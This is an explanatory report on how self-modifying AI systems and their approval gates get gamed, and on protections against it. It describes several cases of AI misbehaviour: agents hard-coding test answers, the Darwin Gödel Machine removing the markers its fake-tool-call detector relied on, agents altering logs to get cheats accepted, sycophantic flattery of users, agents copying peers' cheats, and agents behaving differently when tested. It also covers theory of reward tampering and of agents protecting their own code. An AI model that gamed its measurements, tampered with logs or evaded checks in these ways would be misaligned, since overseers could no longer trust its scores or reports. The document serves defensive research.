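| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No choice of rooms reverses the true order |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores more than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | No choice of rooms reverses the true order |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score more than the kitchen, which is worth more |

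All four proxies look like reasonable simplifications. Whether one is safe depends on the exact true values, which people usually don't know when they choose a proxy.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. If a system can also vary its behaviour at random, the condition becomes much harder to meet. Suppose the airline uses the share of complaints that its agent fully resolves as a proxy. The airline values a full resolution at 10, partial help at 6 and no help at 0, but the proxy scores them 1, 0 and 0. As long as each agent treats every complaint alike, the proxy never ranks a worse agent above a better one. But an agent that fully resolves one complaint in ten and ignores the rest scores 0.1, while one that gives every customer partial help scores 0, even though their average values to the airline are 1 and 6. A gate that used this proxy would replace the helpful agent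 with the one that ignores most customers.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the possible versions include every random mixture of actions, an unhackable proxy must either give all versions the same score or rank them exactly as the true objective does. This is because a version's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true objective use different weights in a way that changes the ranking, some change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only versions that already score well, or only versions that behave almost predictably.

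So a proxy that is simpler than the true objective but still distinguishes between versions is hackable under these conditions. But Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite list of versions always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. This helps little in practice, because identifying that proxy requires knowing the true objective, and a self-modifying system keeps adding versions to the list.

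Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. They give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its dishwashing score might be poor even though its true value is enormous, but nobody needs to worry about that possibility. Hackability means only that gaming is possible. They suggest that later work should account for how likely a system is to encounter each badly ranked pair.

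*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition better suited to a gate. It starts from a base version, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true objective under that version's behaviour. Reward hacking then occurs if a system optimised for the proxy performs worse on the true objective than the base version. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. If the incumbent is the base version, the definition covers harmful changes but not changes that raise the score and achieve nothing, which a gate also needs to detect.

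The correlation also comes from the base version's behaviour, and a candidate may behave very differently. Short conversations may be a good sign while an agent is trying to help, because easy problems take less time, but not when a new version shortens conversations by discouraging questions.

### Why selection keeps a gaming change

A change can game a measurement without anybody intending it. For example, a model might tidy up some logging code and accidentally break the counter that records failures. Fewer recorded failures improve the score, and the gate responds to the score, so it will rate the change highly.

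Suppose a system whose true success rate is 50% writes 100 candidate changes to itself and tests each on 100 tasks. If 99 of them make no difference, the best of those will score about 62% or 63% by luck. If the other one adds 30 points by gaming the measurement, it will score about 80% and almost certainly win.

Gaming can dominate the results even if few proposals do it. If one proposal in a hundred games the measurement, a run of 100 proposals has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does, and a run of 300 has a 95% chance. A better search makes gaming more likely to appear because it examines more proposals and is better at finding whatever raises the score.

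Cheating on one task makes one result wrong, but a cheat that becomes part of the agent can affect every later task, and the system will build later versions on it. The cheat also raises the score that honest changes must beat. In the example, the next candidate might raise the true success rate from 50% to 60%, but the gate would reject it for falling short of the inflated 80%. The gate would reject every honest improvement of less than 30 points but accept a candidate that gamed the measurement even more.

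### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. People, rather than the model itself, made and approved this change, but they used the kind of checks that a self-modifying system might use to approve its own changes, and most of the results were favourable.

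OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

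Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good. In live A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI gave the positive measurements more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

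The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users did prefer the new model during the short A/B test. Nobody had tampered with the ratings, and the test was not obviously too small or badly run. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As with the removed email check in Park and Choi's website experiment, an accurate external measurement favoured a change that people had good reason to reject.

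Changes that had each passed separately seem to have done harm together, as can happen when approved rules accumulate. But OpenAI did not publish a test that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed.

### Tests that agents can pass without doing the work

Software tests seem harder to pass by sounding persuasive, but they check only a small part of what a program should do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination.

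For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping the results as separate operations, while a hidden test would require both in one query. The written specification already demanded such combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both sets. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

*gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.*

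Every frontier agent came close to passing all the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones, but the hidden test scores varied widely. Claude Code, for example, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores across the three search methods used to choose which attempt to develop further. More capable models generally had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

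The gaps were also larger on larger tasks. For tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the worst gap was 21 points. For tasks that needed more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though task size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

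Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Some agents built programs that recognised the test inputs and did little else. Others wrote the individual features properly but failed to connect them, which could be poor engineering. The difference matters less for a gate, because the visible score overstates the program's quality in both cases.

Keeping the best-scoring attempt may make the problem worse, but the results differ by agent. With Codex, the gap was largest under the method that always kept the program with the highest visible score. With OpenCode, that method did better than a more elaborate search. When the agents had more steps, the typical gap did not disappear, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. These results fit the argument about selection, but they don't show that one selection rule is always worse than another.

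The software that runs a test can also have a flaw. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight widely used benchmarks for AI agents. It got perfect or almost perfect scores on most of them without solving any tasks, and its lowest score was 73%.

The researchers built this agent to cheat, so the audit shows how weak the benchmarks were but doesn't measure how often ordinary agents exploit them. Ordinary agents do sometimes find such flaws, though. Buntz also cites a 2025 finding by METR that models at the time gamed certain research tasks in up to 100% of attempts when they could see how the scoring worked. A self-modifying system that runs thousands of tests against one of these benchmarks has many chances to find the same flaws, and its gate would keep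 the changes that exploit them.

### A program that removed the evidence

In one well-documented case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own source code, altered the recording. Zhang and colleagues started it with a single agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed, so only the program around it could improve.

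In each round, the software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It is more likely to pick agents with higher scores and fewer working descendants, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200 tasks. Agents that still work join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

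The agent cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In the main run, two agents in the best version's ancestry scored lower than their parents. Later versions made several attempts at a problem and used a second model to choose among them.

Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks. The same improvement was smaller on the full set, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so part of the gain on the 50 tasks was probably chance overfitting. These results are from 2025, with models that are now old.

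Most of the SWE-bench gain seems to have been real. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original program solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. The program evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original's score. A program that had only learned to exploit SWE-bench's tests would be unlikely to do so well on another benchmark.

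Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a different objective, which was to modify itself until the model stopped making up tool results. In very long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect the invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program insert special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point per task if its logs contained no invented calls, and then up to one more for using tools whenever the program called the model. Its final score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

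After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 without gaming the measurement. Its ancestors had improved the logging, and it removed invented tool calls from the model's output when no tool had run. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector therefore found no imitated markers, and the model could keep inventing tool calls.

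The change looked harmless in the code. It replaced the markers with the same information in a different format, and a comment described this as a switch to a structured format. A reviewer who did not know what the markers were for could easily have approved it. Nobody can tell from the code whether the model meant to defeat the detector or thought it was tidying up.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agent. They found that hiding it made gaming less frequent, but it did not prevent this case. The agent did not control the detector, but its own program wrote the markers, so the measurement as a whole was not external telemetry in the sense used here.

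The researchers noticed the change because they examined the winning agents. An automatic gate that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one with a perfect 2.0 over the honest one with 1.67, even though the honest agent's solution was better. There were only three tasks, so the honest agent probably missed a perfect score by no more than one point on one task.

### Theories of reward tampering

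Theorists predicted this kind of behaviour before language-model agents existed. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They asked which ideal agents, with unlimited computing power, would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would constantly use a box that lets it replace its own observations, because it could then set its observed reward to the maximum. An agent built to reach a goal would make itself observe that it has reached the goal, if this is quicker than reaching it. An agent built to predict its observations correctly would replace them with an easily predictable sequence. Only an agent built to learn as much as possible about the world would avoid constant use of the box, since observations it invents teach it nothing new.

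For the agent that maximises reward, Ring and Orseau work out how sure it must be that the box exists. Let *p* be that probability and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), which allows for the best possible reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

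*p > 1 / (2 − r).*

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the figure is 91%. So an agent has more reason to gamble on the box when its honest work earns less.

Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's proof requirement would not stop the agent from using the box. If the machine's utility function is the reward it receives, it can correctly prove that faking the reward is worthwhile. The fault is in the objective, so requiring a proof does not prevent it.

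Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can rewrite. In a simplified case, an ideal reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box lets it give itself the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact, so it only needs to protect its code. This result applies to ideal agents under special conditions and does not predict how a coding assistant would behave.

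*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward, from other forms of gaming, such as exploiting a badly chosen reward while leaving that process alone. It divides tampering into two types. In one, the agent changes the function that calculates the reward, and in the other, it changes the information that function receives.

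One example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. It receives a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. It could change its reward function so that rocks earn points, or it could make a rock look like a diamond. The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers resemble the disguised rock, because the researchers' scoring code remained intact but no longer received the information it needed.

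Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal, made in different forms by several earlier writers, for removing the agent's incentive to change its reward function. The agent should judge each possible future by its present reward function, not by the one it would have in that future. If it rewrote the function to reward collecting rocks, it would later collect rocks, which is a bad outcome by the present function, so it has no reason to make the change. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine likewise judges a new objective by the old one.

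Having an agent judge everything by its present objective has two weaknesses for a self-modifying system. If that objective is wrong, the agent has a reason to resist correction. Everitt and colleagues treat improperly preventing an update to the reward function as tampering too. The proposal also doesn't protect against false information, since an agent can keep its objective and still corrupt the logs that feed it. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the proposal with other design principles that protect the inputs.

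They look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of what can affect what. If no path runs from the agent's actions through some part of the reward process to its reward, the agent has no reason to influence that part to earn more. If there is a path, an incentive may exist, but the diagram can't show that it does.

This analysis is about agents that plan to obtain reward. A loop that generates candidates and keeps the best can game its measurement without such an agent. Even if the model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine was not planning to raise its score, the search would still have given the top score to the version without markers. Removing an agent's incentive to tamper therefore helps only if the gate doesn't also select for tampering.

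Tampering can also be hard to separate from other kinds of gaming. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function that could account for the effects of tampering could penalise it like any other bad outcome. The distinction still helps engineers, because moving the log out of the agent's reach could have prevented the missing markers but would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering its users.

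### How one cheat leads to others

The routes can occur together. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then cooperated for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats, partly by trying to alter logs.

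Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, argues that such behaviour comes from training models relentlessly on imperfect measures like user approval and task completion. He is an economist and presents part of this explanation as a suspicion, but he also quotes the reasoning of one agent that recognised an attack was out of bounds and justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it."

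*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on peer influence with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Most experiments used programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

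Many of the agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs. Software labelled each program accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. In some experiments Vaid put a cheating program in the record and changed only its label. These are the main results for GPT-5.6-Luna, the model used in about 80% of the sessions.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
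|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest programs in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is far too large to dismiss for that reason. In the experiment with the reviewer, the gate worked almost perfectly, approving only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat produced one themselves. When software applied the label without a reviewer, most agents copied a rejected cheat.

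Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Acceptance may act as permission, and agents often mentioned it when explaining why they had copied a cheat. Agents that had seen no cheat also cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, compared with 4 of 68 otherwise. The record may also show agents how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes a test no program can pass without cheating. That would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. The two explanations are compatible, and the difference between the labels suggests that permission matters a good deal.

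Vaid studied agents in a team rather than successive versions of one agent, but came close to the second case by presenting the accepted cheat to some agents as their own earlier attempt. They copied it in 72 of 84 cases, compared with 84 of 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. A self-modifying agent that reads a record of its own accepted changes may therefore repeat a cheat almost as readily as it would copy one from a teammate.

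Cheating carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Most of the effect apparently came from the conversation itself, so an agent that carries its full history forward may be at greater risk than one that keeps short notes.

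Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and no program had a label. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem, so the behaviour did not always carry over to a new task.

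Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20% of agents still copied a cheat without a label. When the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% copied it.

The effect also depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it held one. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions separate research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

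All the tasks were programming problems that no honest program could pass, which probably encouraged cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The researchers also used language models to confirm which programs were cheats, but did not show them which condition each program came from.

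The result with rejected cheats is the most troublesome for self-modifying systems. These systems usually keep records of failed changes to learn from them, and some feed those records into the next proposal. If a rejected change contains a cheat, the record gives the agent a working example. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying, or whether an accepted cheat that enters an agent's long-term memory or training data would have a lasting effect.

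## How to protect the measurement, and what each protection costs

No single protection blocks every way of gaming a measurement. Most also require more time or data, or make the gate reject more good changes.

### Locking the evaluator and the data

The most basic protection is to prevent the system from writing to the scoring code, the logs that this code reads, the test data and the record of past decisions. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how much such restrictions help.

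The agents had to improve programs that train models for three tasks: assessing credit risk, classifying images and detecting the sentiment of a text. In each run, the agent could propose changes to any file in a folder containing the training program, the scoring program and the data. It could cheat by changing the scoring program or by letting the training program read the test data. Software logged which files the training program opened.

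Atinafu and Cohen first used a scripted attacker that tried both cheats. They ran it 120 times under each of four arrangements, with each of two language models. The results were the same for both models.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks on the scoring program | Successful attacks on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| No locks | 100% | 100% |
| Score calculated with an untouched outside copy | 0% | 100% |
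| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both locks | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped only the cheat it was designed for. None of the 120 runs against both locks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and a different attack might succeed more often.

The researchers also ran ordinary agents, whose prompt asked for a better score and did not mention cheating. These agents changed the scoring program in half of the runs, but the log recorded no attempt to read the test data during training. Their edits had no effect on the score when it came from the outside copy.

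That rate of one half is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring program as an attempt to cheat, and they used two small, old models. They also pooled two agent designs without reporting results for each, so the rate could be one half because one design always edited the scoring program and the other never did.

When the agent changed nothing, the two locks together added about 2% to the median running time. With ordinary agents, the arrangements that used an outside copy added 25–31%, because these agents triggered more rounds of evaluation and each round needed trusted checks. Blocking the test data alone added only a few percent.

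The file log could miss files that the training program opened through a separate program. Operators therefore need to test their locks, as Park and Choi did with a secret string. A lock on the scoring code also doesn't help if the system writes the raw records that the code reads.

### Counting the results somewhere else

Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a week and fails 100 of them. A change to its code then stops half of the failures from reaching the log. The logged failure rate drops from 10% to 5%, although the agent works no better. A standard test of the difference gives a *z* of about 4.2, so a gate would accept the change. Collecting more data would only raise *z*, because the log would still miss half of the failures.

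The payment company's database provides an independent count, because its software adds an entry only when money reaches a customer. Every request should end in a refund or a logged failure, so

*unexplained requests = requests − refunds paid − logged failures.*

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, counted by the airline's website | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refunds in the payment database | 900 | 900 |
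| Failures in the agent's log | 100 | 50 |
| Unexplained requests | 0 | 50 |

The 50 unexplained requests show that failures are missing, but totals alone can be misleading. If the new version also paid 50 customers twice, the database would contain 950 refunds and the number of unexplained requests would return to zero. The airline can avoid this by matching requests to refunds by reference number and comparing the amounts. Some mismatches will have harmless causes, such as payments that arrive a day late, so the airline also needs a baseline for how many to expect.

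This method works only for tasks that leave a trace in another system, which answering a question about baggage rules does not. Marking a task as complete is a poor substitute. *AskALCF* analysed 2,211 support tickets and found that 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved, and that 319 resolved tickets had never been marked complete.

### Hidden tests and model judges

Hiding the checks makes it harder to tailor a change to them, but hidden checks can leak. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives the results of SWE-bench's hidden tests to the model that proposes its changes, as *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* points out. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) describe an accidental leak in Hyperagents, another self-modifying system. The software had removed the hidden tests and model solutions from the agent's folder but left them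 in the version history, where an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found them. Hidden checks also give an honest agent less to learn from, although this made little difference in Park and Choi's experiment.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with model judges as ways to catch cheating. The researchers gave three coding agents from 2025 (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) 154 hard programming problems. The agents could read and edit each problem's test cases and the script that ran them. Without telling the agents, the researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. The judges read each problem and the agent's final program. People then reviewed the programs that a judge or another automatic check had flagged.

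Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were cheats, such as programs with the expected answers hard-coded. Three used shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three programs by Claude Code whose shortcuts passed every test. A separate alarm flagged changes to the test files, but most of what it caught was Gemini CLI deleting the test script after its correct program had passed.

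On the 145 problems with sound tests, the two best judges made no known errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests add very little to a good judge, but their evidence is limited for such a strong conclusion. The 308 programs used to compare the judges contained only 12 cheats, most of them on the nine problems with faulty tests. A cheat that escaped every automatic check would also have escaped human review, so missing it would not have counted as an error.

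Hidden tests are more useful as a gate than this comparison suggests. The four honest programs were false alarms in a search for cheats, but they were faulty, so a gate should reject them. The judges decided only whether a program cheated, and a program can be honest but wrong, as 35% of Claude Code's programs were on the sound problems.

The success of these judges seems to conflict with Advani's finding that judges were little better than chance at spotting customer-service agents' false claims of success. Much of the difference probably arises because a hard-coded answer is in the program the judge reads, whereas the evidence of a refund is in a database the judge does not see. A lack of evidence may also explain why GPT-5 missed two cheats in Gabor and colleagues' study. Both were on a problem with a wrong test case, and GPT-5 had not received the test cases, so code written to satisfy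 the wrong one may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

Access to the evidence is only part of the explanation. Advani's judges could read the agent's tool calls and results, and giving them the full task specification did not help. The simple word-counting detector worked almost as well when Advani trained it without the agent's closing message, so the rest of the record contained useful evidence. The judges in *EvilGenie* had an easier task because the programs were short and the prompt listed the kinds of cheating to look for. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs, and cite another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, where this happened. A judge is therefore a reasonable check for known kinds of cheating in a short program, but a poor way to confirm that something happened in another system.

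### A measurement that never guides selection

A gate's hidden tests still influence which changes survive, so a system can slowly adapt to them through the verdicts. An operator can therefore hold back a second measurement and use it only to check versions the gate has already accepted. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* describes an experiment with three separate sets of questions. The agent received feedback on 180 questions, the gate used another 180, and a final 240 served only to score the results. If the gate's score keeps rising while the held-back score stays flat, the system is probably overfitting the gate's tests or gaming them.

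The main drawback of holding tasks back is that the gate can't use them to reduce its own noise. Small held-back sets also give imprecise estimates. *AskALCF* describes a reserve of 52 expert-labelled conversation turns, and a success rate of about 70% on that many turns has a standard error of more than six percentage points.

It is also hard to keep a held-back measurement out of every decision. *AskALCF* reports that the reserved turns were not used to propose or select changes, but it also reports that one revision of a judge's instructions was reverted after agreement with the experts on those turns fell from 72% to 66%. One such decision reveals little about the held-back set, but an operator who reverts a change whenever the held-back score falls is using that score as a second gate and should then collect a new set.

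Using new tasks does not help if the held-back score relies on the same faulty proxy as the gate. If the gate rewards short conversations, for example, the held-back score could count complaints instead.

### Signals that fail differently

Suppose a gate accepts a change only if two checks both approve it, and each check misses 20% of harmful changes. The gate accepts 4% of harmful changes if the checks' errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. Adding the second check also makes the gate reject more good changes. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently of the other, the gate rejects 19%.

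*Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data-analysis system that checks each edit in two ways. First, a separate model inspects the edit for hard-coded examples, unsupported rules and changes outside its intended scope. This could catch a cheat that raises the score. The software then runs the old and new versions and compares them on the cases that the edit should improve, on other tasks and on protected behaviour. This could catch a sensible-looking edit that breaks something. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, the agent kept only one edit, and no other edit had clear support from several kinds of test. Five results favoured it, including results on full episodes and on tasks the agent had not used before, and none went against it.

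Two model judges may be much less independent than they seem. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, two supposedly separate judges turned out to be identical for 16 comparisons, and they agreed on 15 of them. That agreement is almost no evidence that the verdicts were right. On the other 60 comparisons, the judges had different instructions but were still the same model, and they agreed 51 times.

Giving reviewers different instructions may not be enough if they all judge changes by the same score. Roesner and Kohno report that three model reviewers with different prompts endorsed a harmful change because it improved the agent's benchmark result. When the researchers added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto insecure changes, it approved one insecure change before objecting to the next.

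Combining different kinds of check may help only slightly if one of them is weak. Advani combined the word-counting detector with a model judge, and the AUROC rose from 0.834 to 0.855.

### Records that the system cannot rewrite

An append-only record accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. This prevents a system from hiding its failed attempts or restoring an error budget it has already used. One way to build such a record is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

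A person who controls the whole record can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, so someone else must keep a copy of the latest one. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* includes a dated hash for each version of its analysis plan, and acknowledges that this documents their order but is not an independent registry.

The record also needs a rule for missing decisions. In *AskALCF*, reviewers' decisions go into an append-only store, separate from the analysis they reviewed. If a reviewer doesn't answer, the item stays "uncertain" and is never treated as approved.

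Such a record can be wrong even if nobody alters it. In the refund example, the missing failures never reached the log. A permanent record may also conflict with a duty to delete customers' personal data. Vaid's agents often copied cheats that a gate had rejected, so it may be safer to give the system only a summary of its rejected changes.

### Human review of a sample

People can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, but they cannot examine everything. Suppose a gate accepts 200 changes a month and five of them game the measurement. A reviewer who examines 20 at random has only a 41% chance of seeing any of the five. It makes sense to also examine the changes with the largest measured gains, since successful gaming often produces large gains.

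Advani's results show how much better a targeted sample can be. The table shows what happens if people review the runs that the word-counting detector ranks as most suspicious.

| Share of runs reviewed | False successes found | Reviewed runs that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

Reviewing a random 10% sample would find only about 10% of the false successes. Some reviews should still be random, because otherwise reviewers never learn what the detector misses. A system might also learn to evade the detector. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdicts of detectors and judges changed in roughly 20–25% of cases.

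To save reviewers' time, Wang and Qi suggest letting a system edit its prompts, tool descriptions and skills unattended, but only after tests show that the program or judge approving the edits is accurate enough. A person would still have to approve irreversible changes, however good the automatic check. Reviewers make mistakes too, and the edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers looked like ordinary tidying.

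### Correcting a faulty measure

Locking tests against edits protects faulty tests as well as good ones. Nine of the problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the other 145. Gabor and colleagues accept that an agent may be doing something useful when it edits such a test to allow every correct answer.

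The agent should therefore be able to report a faulty test, but somebody else should decide whether to change it, ideally a person who is responsible for the measure's accuracy and gains nothing from a higher score. The developers may also be under pressure to show progress, so whoever changes the test should record the old version and the reason for the change in the append-only record. The measure's owner should also run audits without waiting for reports, since audits like Ren and Ahn's can find faults that no agent has mentioned. An outsider can also contaminate a benchmark, as Roesner and Kohno demonstrated with self-modifying coding agents, so its owner must control where the tests come from as well as who can edit them.

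A system can help improve its own evaluator as long as it doesn't supply the standard for judging the improvement. *AskALCF* describes how a team did this for the software that diagnoses why the assistant's answers fail.

1. Three scientists labelled 150 recorded turns with the correct diagnosis, and a fourth resolved their disagreements. The software stored a hash of the labels and checked before each test that nobody had changed them.
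2. A human reviewer proposed one limited change to the diagnostic software. The reviewer named in advance the diagnoses that should improve and a control group that should stay the same.
3. The team ran the changed software on the labelled turns.
4. The team accepted the change only if the named diagnoses improved and the control group remained stable.

The team tested 12 changes and accepted three. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 turns, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 reserved turns. Most of the rejected changes were meant to alter a model judge's conclusion without giving it new evidence.

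The team also measured the noise by rewording a prompt without changing its meaning. This altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, and only two diagnoses changed in both. A gain of a few turns could therefore be chance, even on fixed data. The experts' labels can also be wrong or outdated, so people have to renew them. Automating the renewal would move the problem to whatever checks the labels.

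After the evaluator changes, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Suppose the old evaluator gave the incumbent 80%, and a stricter new one gives the incumbent 74% and the candidate 77%. The candidate is three points better, but it would look three points worse if its score were compared with the incumbent's old one. The operator must therefore score the incumbent again with the new evaluator, along with any older version that serves as a baseline.

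### Self-report as a lead

An agent's own account can be right when its reviewers are wrong. In one of Roesner and Kohno's runs, an agent warned that a change it had adopted was unsafe and proposed limiting it. The model reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the unsafe change remained.

A warning like this should go to someone who can investigate it. Training agents to confess may produce more such warnings. The agent's report can be allowed to pause a change or add cases to its test. It should not be able to approve a change or remove cases from a test or a reviewer's list, because the agent would then partly control whether its own changes are accepted.

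### Behaviour that differs under test

Even a well-protected test is misleading if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. The simplest example is a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. A language model might also recognise a test from invented names or unusually tidy data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites a March 2026 Anthropic post about evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark.

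Tests are harder for a system to recognise as tests when they are based on real cases and keep the irrelevant details. An operator can also compare a change's effect in tests with its effect on a random share of live tasks. This comparison could reveal, for example, that a change raises the success rate from 80% to 88% in tests but lowers it from 80% to 78% in live use.

This gap could mean that the candidate recognised the tests, that the tests were too easy in a way that particularly suited it, or that they covered different requests. In any of these cases, the operator should not rely on the test score to accept the candidate.

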